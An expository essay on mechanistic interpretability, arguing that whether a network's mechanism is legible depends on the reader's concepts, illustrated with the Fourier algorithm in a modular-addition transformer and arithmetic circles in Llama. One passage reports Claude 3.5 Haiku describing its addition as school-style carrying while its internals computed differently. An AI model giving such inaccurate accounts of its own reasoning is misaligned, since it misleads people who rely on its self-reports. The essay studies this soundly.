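# Whether a neural network's mechanism is legible depends on what its reader knows

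## Networks, descriptions and readers

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers can usually read every number inside the network, but Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says that although they understand each neuron's simple arithmetic exactly, they cannot say why all that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. They need to explain the connection in words, formulas or code that a reader can understand. Whether a reader understands the explanation depends partly on the network and partly on what the reader already knows. For example, a procedure built from waves and frequencies is clear to an engineer who works with signals, but most other people can make little sense of it.

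### What a network is made of

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input list by a grid of numbers, called *weights*, and then applies a simple function to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs are close to the examples in the training data. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with each input while the trained weights stay fixed.

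A *neuron* is a single unit in such a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies the function and outputs the result, its activation. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 that receives 5 and 3 computes 5 − 3 and outputs 2; if it receives 3 and 5, the sum is −2 and it outputs 0. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers work on each position separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" only for the units in the middle of the MLP layers, which is the usual sense.

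Words have to enter the network as numbers too. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A *one-hot* input has one slot for every possible token, with a 1 in the slot of the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used this encoding for a small transformer that adds whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The number 5 goes in as 113 slots with a 1 in the sixth. This input doesn't show that 5 is next to 6, or even that it is a quantity, so any arithmetic has to come from the weights. The first grid of weights has a column of 128 numbers for each possible input, and multiplying the grid by a one-hot list picks out one column. Those columns alone contain 14,464 numbers, with no obvious pattern.

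### Reverse engineering

The most direct way to describe a network is to list its output for every input. For the small adding network, this table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 lines. A language model's table could not be written out, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are already 10⁵⁰ different texts ten tokens long.

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), notes that programmers face the same explosion of possible inputs when they have only a program's compiled form, machine instructions without comments or names. They can still understand the program because its instructions are a finite description of its behaviour over a practically endless range of inputs. Olah compares a network's weights to the program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons (or combinations of them) to variables. A programmer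 can't interpret the line "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for, and a weight likewise means little until one knows what the activations it connects represent. Olah also concludes that explaining a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, so the explanation is unlikely to be short.

A network's *mechanism* is the series of steps by which its weights turn an input into an output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of recovering a mechanism into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposals. By their definition, a person understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more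 precisely.

A description can match a network's outputs and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose one person works out 5 × 18 by adding 18 five times and another by halving 180. An account of the first person's method predicts the second person's answers perfectly but is false about how she reaches them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two standards in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the description and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires that the intermediate values in the description closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. The second standard is the one that matters for mechanisms, so a *faithful* description here means one that matches the internal steps as well as the outputs. Matching the steps also matters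 in practice, because two procedures that agree on every input tried so far may differ on the next.

### The same numbers in another basis

Take the eight numbers that cos(2πt/8) gives for t = 0 to 7, rounded to three decimals:

1, 0.707, 0, −0.707, −1, −0.707, 0, 0.707

Where one reader sees a list of decimals, another sees a single wave that completes one cycle in eight steps, and can describe the whole list as "frequency one, height one".

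The two readers are writing the same list in different bases. A *basis* is a set of directions that can be mixed to make any list of numbers, and the entries written down are the amounts of each direction. The first reader's basis consists of eight one-hot lists, and the list above is a mixture of six of them. The second reader's basis consists of eight waves: a flat line, a cosine and a sine for each of one, two and three cycles, and a zigzag that alternates between 1 and −1. To find how much of a wave a list contains, one multiplies the two entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the wave's squared entries. For the one-cycle cosine, the products and the squares both add up to 4, so the amount is 1. For the zigzag, the products are 1 − 0.707 + 0 + 0.707 − 1 + 0.707 + 0 − 0.707, which add up to 0, and the other six waves also give 0. In this basis, called the Fourier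 basis, the list is therefore 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The numbers themselves have not changed, since anyone can multiply the wave back out and recover the same decimals. The wave basis is also not simpler in general. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 needs one entry in the first reader's basis but a mixture of five waves in the second's.

The activations of a layer are a list of this kind, and researchers have disagreed for years about which basis to read them in. Neurons are the obvious choice, and Olah gives a reason to expect them to work: the simple function in a layer acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, much as a processor that operates on bytes encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte. But many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, and the field largely turned to sparse autoencoders,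 auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a mixture of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Some researchers have recently returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the directions these autoencoders learn.

Some of the apparent disorder also came from looking at what activates a neuron rather than what it contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron contributes the name "John" to the output. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the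 time or less.

### Who has to understand it

A *reader* is any person or AI system that has to understand a description of a mechanism. Definitions of interpretability tend to mention readers only in passing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the idea that interpreting a system means explaining what it does in human-understandable terms, then observes that much depends on which humans the explanation is for; mechanistic interpretability explains things for theorists. A review of the psychology by the US standards institute NIST reports that people differ systematically in how much meaning they can draw from a precise explanation of a model's output, partly because of their skills and personality traits.

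Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that the best explanation always depends on the interpreter's initial concepts and expectations, and on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation. A reader's *vocabulary* is the set of concepts they can use without having them defined first. A signal engineer's vocabulary includes "frequency", while a ten-year-old's may include little more advanced than "remainder". A mechanism is *legible* if a given reader can understand it with a given amount of effort. Both qualifications are needed, because someone who can't understand a mechanism in ten minutes may understand it after a term of trigonometry.

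Other properties of a mechanism or a description do not depend on the reader. A description is *compact* if it is much shorter than a list of the weights or of all inputs and outputs. The formal measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. Compactness alone does not produce understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that it is far from obvious that a zip file makes anything clearer than the original did. Compactness is also relative to the size of the network, but a reader's capacity does not grow with the network. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about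 14,000 to about 286,000, which gives a reader about twenty times as many neurons to follow.

A mechanism is *clean* if it has a compact and accurate description, regardless of who can read it. Researchers do not always distinguish this from legibility. Cammarata uses the two words interchangeably in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay that helped renew interest in neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but concedes that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". Whoever describes the neuron decides that, so the estimate depends on the network's readers as well as the network.

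### Clean but unreadable, readable but wrong

Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers with a clean mechanism that many people could not read. According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, the model represents a number as positions on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a different number. Seventeen is 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10 and 17 on the circle for 100. To add two numbers, the model adds the remainders on each circle separately. This description takes only a few lines, and the underlying research paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), traces the sums to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer. Goodfire expects the scheme to strike people as alien, though it is a common mathematical technique, the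 Fourier decomposition. The researchers call their account incomplete because, to change the model's answers by moving the circles, they had to enlarge them to many times their natural size.

A description can also be easy to follow but wrong. In their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported asking Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Inside the model, however, the researchers found no carrying. One set of steps estimates the size of the sum, another looks up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and combining the two gives 95. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several standard methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks whose weights are still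 random and that therefore have no learned mechanism to explain.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) measures something close to the two properties in a model designed from the start to be easy to read. It tests whether each unit responds selectively to a definite condition and whether the unit's output corresponds to a recognisable category of words. Most units pass the first test, but only about half pass the second, and the concepts without a name are the abstract ones.

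### What to ask of an explanation

Faithful explanations can still differ in precision and generality. *Precision* is how closely a description reproduces what the network computes, including its errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. The 2.9% limit in the study by inneratom-ai is one such choice. It might be precise enough for steering a chatbot but much too loose for a safety guarantee. *Generality* is how wide a range of inputs, tasks or networks one description covers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the component for sums of 6 and 9 also helps predict when an astronomical observation will end and in which year a journal volume appeared, so a description of it covers far more than written sums.

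*Intuitiveness* is how readily a reader can use a description to predict behaviour without working through the calculation. For example, a reader who pictures the months on a clock face, with February opposite August, can see at a glance that February comes six months after August. Llama's internal representations of the months do form a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that the model doesn't go round it to get the answer. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, as it would in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February. Describing the model's method as a clock face is therefore more intuitive but less faithful than describing it as addition.

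Researchers disagree about which of these qualities should count when they conflict, and for which reader. One view is that a good explanation is intuitive to people, so that they can predict what the network will do. A second is that it should be compact and exact, even if no one finds it intuitive. A third is that an explanation succeeds if some reader can learn to use it, even if that means learning new concepts.

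## Modular addition read with and without Fourier analysis

The small network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113 is a good case for comparing readers, because researchers have worked out most of its mechanism and have argued publicly about how strange it is. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published a first account online in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues gave the full evidence in 2023. They described the mechanism using trigonometry. A mathematician who read the account recognised a textbook operation, and another reader recognised a clock.

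### The algorithm in trigonometric terms

The network receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the number with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but its predictions on the other pairs were worse than random guesses. Around pass 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, so by then it must have had a general method. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

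The method treats numbers as angles. It uses a whole number k from 1 to 56, called the frequency, and sets w = 2πk/113, where 2π is a full turn. The number a then becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. The first grid of weights makes this conversion, which is easy because the grid only has to hold 113 values of each function, one for each input. Nanda pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2023) that any other function of the input would be equally easy to memorise.

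Next, the attention and MLP layers multiply the stored values for a by those for b and combine the products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the standard addition formulas of trigonometry, and they amount to turning by wa and then by wb. Because k full turns end where they started, a + b and a + b − 113 give the same point on the circle, and the network gets the remainder without dividing. The last weights then turn back by wc for each candidate answer c:

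cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights, so this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. The cosine is 1 if c is the right answer, because the turns cancel, and less than 1 for every other c. The network computes this cosine at several frequencies and adds the results to get the score for c.

The same calculation is short enough to do by hand for remainders after division by 7. Take a = 3 and b = 5, which add up to 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees, and the stored values are:

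cos(3w) = −0.9010, sin(3w) = 0.4339

cos(5w) = −0.2225, sin(5w) = −0.9749

The first formula gives cos(8w) = (−0.9010)(−0.2225) − (0.4339)(−0.9749) = 0.623, and the second gives sin(8w) = 0.782. Eight steps around a seven-step circle end one step past the start, so these are also cos(w) and sin(w). The score for c = 1 is therefore 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. The table gives the scores for all seven candidates, rounded after adding the two terms.

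| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 gives the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score only 0.377 lower. At frequency 2, each step covers twice the angle, so 0 and 2 score lower and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 4 and 5. Adding the scores from both frequencies raises the right answer's lead to 1.599. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same score.

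With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives the correct answer a much smaller lead. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. The network converts scores into probabilities, so two nearly tied answers would get similar probabilities unless the weights were very large, and training penalises large weights through *weight decay*. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) explain that using several frequencies reduces the error without larger weights.

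### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues checked the steps separately, because correct answers alone cannot show that this description is faithful. When they rewrote the first grid of weights in the Fourier basis, it had sizeable entries at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the 512 neurons to the scores form a grid of 57,856 numbers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies, reproduce that grid with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

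The researchers then measured the neurons' output along each of those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The addition formula requires the two coefficients to be the same size, and they nearly are. In all ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Most individual neurons are also simple in this basis. For 433 of the 512, waves at one frequency and their products account for over 85% of the variation. How the neurons come to multiply waves is less well explained.

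*Ablation* tests a description more directly, by deleting or replacing part of a computation to see what happens to the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output and keeping the rest made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The network therefore relies on the five frequencies to add, and what the description leaves out is mostly noise, so a computation that follows the description is slightly more accurate than the full network.

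Four more training runs from other random starting weights led to the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies that differed each time. Runs with two layers, and runs that used 53 or 109 as the modulus instead of 113, also led to it. Pearce and colleagues found the algorithm in a network with only 24 neurons that works with remainders after division by 67. They also trained a small network that had gone back to memorising even though its weights were periodic, so periodic weights alone don't show that a network uses the algorithm.

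Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues detect gradual learning that the network's answers did not reveal. The network's accuracy on unseen pairs does not improve for thousands of passes, then rises suddenly. The researchers removed the five frequencies from the scores at earlier stages of training and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had trained on. From about pass 1,400, removing them worsened its performance by a steadily growing amount, so the network was already coming to depend on the algorithm. By pass 9,400 the algorithm was largely in place, and the sudden improvement came as the network lost its memorised answers.

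### The same algorithm as convolution

Nanda found the algorithm surprising. He told AXRP that it was "wild" and that he had stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood it. The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn replied in *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness' of the Nanda–Lieberum addition* (2023) that it looks less surprising when one considers exactly what the network receives. Each input is a one-hot list, which represents a number only by the position of its 1. Summaries of the work tend to say that the network is given two numbers, which makes the algorithm seem stranger because it suggests two quantities, and waves are an odd way to add quantities.

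Becker-Kahn therefore reads each list as a function on the 113 positions. Let A(t) be 1 at t = a and 0 everywhere else, and let B(t) be 1 at t = b and 0 everywhere else. Mathematicians call these *indicator functions*. The positions form a ring, because the step after 112 leads back to 0, and with addition on that ring they make up what mathematicians call a *cyclic group*. Adding the numbers now corresponds to a standard operation on functions called *convolution*:

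(A ∗ B)(t) = the sum over all s of A(t − s) × B(s)

The subtraction wraps round the ring. A product in this sum is nonzero only when s = b and t − s = a, so t must be a + b. A ∗ B is therefore the indicator function of a + b, the output the network should learn to produce. For example, with 7 positions, a = 3 and b = 5, the only nonzero product has s = 5 and t = 1, because 1 − 5 = −4, which is position 3 on the ring.

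The *Fourier transform* of a function lists how much of each wave it contains. For frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, the amount is:

Â(k) = the sum over all t of A(t) × e^(−iwt)

e^(−iθ) is shorthand for cos θ − i sin θ, so one complex number holds both a cosine and a sine. Since A has a single 1, the sum has only one nonzero term, cos(wa) − i sin(wa). The network's first grid of weights stores this same cosine and sine for a, apart from the minus sign.

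Convolution becomes easy after this transform, because the transform of A ∗ B is the transform of A times the transform of B. To see why, split e^(−iwt) into e^(−iw(t−s)) × e^(−iws). The terms with t − s then add up to the transform of A, and the terms with s to the transform of B. For the two indicator functions, the product is e^(−iwa) × e^(−iwb) = e^(−iw(a+b)), which is both trigonometric addition formulas in one line. Transforming back gives the value at each position c:

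(1/113) × (1 + 2 × the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the 56 frequencies)

This is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else. Apart from the constants, it is the network's score with 56 frequencies instead of five. For 7 positions, the last column of the table gives (1 + 2 × 3)/7 = 1 for the right answer and (1 − 2 × 0.5)/7 = 0 for all the others.

Convolving with a fixed function generally mixes all 113 entries in the one-hot basis, but in the Fourier basis it only multiplies each entry by its own number. Mathematicians call this *diagonalising* the operation. Becker-Kahn adds that the Fourier basis is essentially the only one that diagonalises every convolution. This is because moving a list one place round the ring is itself a convolution, and the waves are the only lists that this move just multiplies by a constant.

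A reader who knows this theorem has a reason to try the Fourier basis before looking at any weights. But they can't predict from the theorem that the network will use only five frequencies, or how it will multiply the waves. Nanda regards the multiplication as the hard part of the algorithm. Becker-Kahn claimed only that this view mostly explains why the network uses the Fourier basis, and accepted that judgements of naturalness are subjective.

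### The hands of a clock

One commenter on the post pointed out that people already learn modular arithmetic with a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, one turns the hand by a hours and then by b hours, and counts the steps back to 0. The cosine and sine that the network stores are the coordinates of the tip of the hand. The different frequencies are different speeds of rotation, which separate the right answer from the next-best answers. Another commenter thought a turning hand was closer to a rotation matrix than to a Fourier basis. The first agreed that rotations fitted better but still considered the clock a fair analogy.

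A reader can also use the clock to make predictions. At frequency 14, the hand moves 14 marks an hour. After 8 hours it has moved 112 marks, one mark short of a full turn, so a network with only this hand would barely distinguish two answers that differ by 8. The trigonometric formula gives the same near-tie, 0.998, but the reader can find it on the clock without using cosines.

Another comment drew on computer arithmetic. Exponents can be added by multiplying powers of ten, as in 10³ × 10⁵ = 10⁸, and the digits of each power form a one-hot list. Multiplying two long numbers involves convolving their digits, which a well-known fast method does with the Fourier transform.

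All these readers describe the same steps, but some had to learn more beforehand than others. Some disputes about modular addition, however, concern the steps themselves. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) note in *Where Do Features Come From?* that some modified networks use a related procedure, nicknamed the pizza, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm covers the different architectures.

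### Ordinary addition

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the convolution argument also predicts waves in a network that learns ordinary addition, because ordinary addition of one-hot numbers is a convolution too. He guessed that such a network would instead turn each one-hot list back into a magnitude, like a position on a ruler, and add the magnitudes. He had heard that a language model tracks the length of a line of code this way. He also knew of a paper that had found magnitudes in a network trained on ordinary addition, but he warned that the network's architecture more or less forced that result.

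Becker-Kahn answered that the two tasks are hard to separate. Ordinary addition is the same as modular addition with a modulus larger than any sum that comes up. If a network meant to learn addition modulo 113 is trained only on pairs that add up to 112 or less, none of its examples wrap round. Shah agreed, and said that the examples matter and that there was at least some evidence that networks learn a different representation if no example wraps round.

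There is a mathematical reason to expect this of small networks. A network that stores a and b as magnitudes can add them to get s, then give each candidate c the score 2cs − c², which is highest when c = s. Since c is fixed for each output, the network only has to multiply by constants and add. It never has to multiply a term that depends on a by one that depends on b. Storing numbers as magnitudes does not work for addition modulo 113, because the number one step above 112 would also have to equal 0. The Fourier basis may well be the best choice for convolutions in general, but ordinary addition has a shortcut that most convolutions lack.

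Language models have since turned out not to take the shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B adds on the circles that Goodfire described, even though the sums in ordinary text don't wrap round. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier studies that found waves in language models with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These findings count against Shah's guess, at least for models that learn arithmetic from text. But the convolution argument doesn't explain why the periods are these ones either. They all divide 100, so they probably reflect the decimal notation of the text the models learn from. Goodfire's tentative explanation for the smaller circles is similar to the reason the small network uses several frequencies. On the circle for 100, the number 17 is very close to 16 and 18, and the circle for 2 helps to distinguish it from both.

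Months do wrap round, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested Llama on which month comes a given number of months after another. The model was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but its overall accuracy on sums up to 96 was 36.3%. Further training on the task sharpened the model's existing circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. A mathematician who thought only about convolution on a ring of twelve months would have looked for periods that divide twelve, which 5 and 10 do not. The basis a network uses therefore depends on what it has learned before as well as on the operation.

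### Natural in hindsight

Another commenter was reminded of a professor who called a step in a proof trivial, began to doubt it, left the room for ten minutes and came back to say that it was trivial. The commenter would have been far more impressed if someone had used the same reasoning to predict the algorithm in advance. Becker-Kahn's post appeared nine and a half months after Nanda and Lieberum's.

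Becker-Kahn replied that the post had not called anything trivial or obvious, and that the most succinct insights are sometimes the hardest to reach. Mathematical theory usually has to make sense of existing observations before it makes predictions. The commenter accepted this and agreed that finding a frame in which a result seems natural is a form of progress.

There is a little evidence that the algorithm could be foreseen. Shah wrote that one person had come up with it independently after asking how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. Nanda told AXRP about a DeepMind researcher who had done so, possibly the same person. But Nanda also stressed that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight", even though he now finds it obvious. The weights did not change during those weeks of work, so his judgement changed because he had learned something. A feeling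 of obviousness is therefore weak evidence about the network. Mathematicians can study whether training tends to produce waves without asking how surprised anyone was.

### Why training finds waves

Edelman and colleagues answered it for a simplified network with a single layer of neurons that square their input. For a given total size of the weights, a network's *margin* is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, on the input where that lead is smallest. Earlier theory had shown that training with a very weak penalty on large weights tends towards the largest possible margin. Edelman and colleagues proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, the margin is largest only when each neuron's weights form a pure wave at one frequency and the neurons together cover all frequencies. For p = 113, the theorem requires at least 448 neurons. The table for 7 suggests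 why every frequency helps, since only the full set leaves all the wrong answers tied. The theorem doesn't fit the original transformer exactly, because that network has a different design and uses only five frequencies.

The proof covers only the end point of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a theory of how training gets there, in which networks of this kind acquire the waves in steps. To test it, the researchers replaced the one-hot lists with shifted copies of a pattern made from three waves of different strengths. The network's output reproduced the pattern more and more accurately as training went on.

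*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a neuron comes to have one particular frequency, using a network of 512 neurons that adds numbers and gives the remainder after division by 23. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of each of the 11 possible frequencies. The researchers proved that, if those weights are small, each frequency grows independently of the others. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are better aligned. A small advantage compounds until one frequency dominates. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency that is, which would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in every run.

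A single neuron gives unreliable scores. Its contribution to candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where φ is the *phase*, the distance by which the neuron's wave is shifted. Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly round the circle, so the other two terms cancel when the network adds the neurons up. The factor in front does not cancel, and it leaves smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 17 + 9, the right answer is 3, and the runners-up should be 11 and 18. Someone who had only seen the network answer correctly would have no reason to expect those two numbers.

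He and colleagues also took a network trained with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and replaced that function in its neurons without further training. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. This fits their account, in which only the part of the function that treats x and −x alike contributes to the answer.

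*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a result for ReLU itself: if the weights are cosines with random phases, and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This shows that such weights are sufficient, but not that training will produce them, and in very small networks it may not. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. This doesn't contradict the margin theorem, which requires far more than one neuron.

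Legibility also depends on how the network was trained. He and colleagues obtained clean waves without weight decay when they trained on every possible pair. When Nanda and colleagues held most pairs back, their networks learned the general method only with weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not work in any of their runs. They suspect that it favours weights with few non-zero entries in the neuron basis, which makes them less sparse in the Fourier basis. *Dropout*, which switches off neurons at random during training, did produce networks that could add unseen pairs. But the first grid of weights in those networks was not sparse in the Fourier basis, so a reader who looked there for a few clear frequencies, as Nanda had done, would not have found them.

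## The view that legibility depends on the reader

Some readers of the modular addition network recognised a standard operation where others had seen only noise. On one view, legibility always depends on the reader, so no mechanism is legible or illegible in itself. Philosophers of science had already made much of the case for this view by studying computer simulations and theories in physics.

### Opacity and intelligibility

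A large simulation carries out far more steps than any person could follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowing its result. Because the definition is relative to an agent and a time, a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or opaque to someone at first and clear to them later. Humphreys gives the example of mathematical proofs, in which one reader needs a step as part of the justification and another finds it trivial enough to leave out.

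New mathematics can also remove opacity. Scientists can solve some equations only by running a simulation. Humphreys argues that if mathematicians invented functions that solved such equations directly, the route from the model to the result would no longer be opaque, even though the equations would not have changed. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. A complete record of a network's activations presents the same difficulty.

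A reader can know every step and still be unable to use that knowledge. The philosopher Henk de Regt therefore judges theories by what scientists can do with them. He calls a theory *intelligible* to scientists in some context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation, a criterion quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. The reader who used a clock face to predict near-ties in modular addition met this criterion.

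De Regt argues that scientists' skills determine which qualities make a theory intelligible to them. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin thought that understanding something in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. Physicists couldn't make such models for quantum theory, but they learned other ways to see what the theory implies. De Regt (2015) therefore treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave.

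### The interpreter's concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks. Using terms from the philosophy of science, they call explanations *theory-laden* because they depend on the interpreter's concepts, and *value-laden* because they depend on the interpreter's purposes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of theory-ladenness is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers don't tell it which concepts to look for, but the directions it finds still depend partly on their assumptions. Anyone who uses one assumes that a layer combines its concepts by adding directions together, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Some popular designs also assume that a concept is rarely both faint and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that no method can separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about their structure.

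How precise a description needs to be depends on its purpose. The most precise description possible would not suit everyone, because it would include a lot of noise along with the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the field to climate science and public health, where the uses of a result affect how much evidence researchers demand before accepting it.

In their account, a network's learned structure determines a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, and other descriptions are faithful to the extent that they match it. Readers may need different descriptions of that structure, much as they may need translations into different languages. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison, defining interpretation as translating what an algorithm has learned into a language humans can understand. It also notes that human understanding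 ranges from everyday recognition to specialist knowledge.

### How a language model counts characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a language model that learns from them has to predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose a text wraps at 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line, whereas "tin" would have fitted. The model receives only token numbers, which don't show how long a word is or how wide the lines are. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the remainder with the length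 of the word it is about to write.

The researchers began with linear probes, formulas that estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of activations. One such probe accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. The model's representation of the count is more complicated than a magnitude, and the probe's success doesn't rule that out. But a reader who stopped at the probe would conclude that the model stores the count as a magnitude, as Rohin Shah had heard.

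One way to describe the representation is as a set of separate features. The researchers searched a dictionary of ten million learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and found ten that track the position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Neuroscientists know a similar arrangement from animals' *place cells*, which fire at particular locations.

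The other description is a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. The ten features lie along this curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce it closely, apart from slight kinks.

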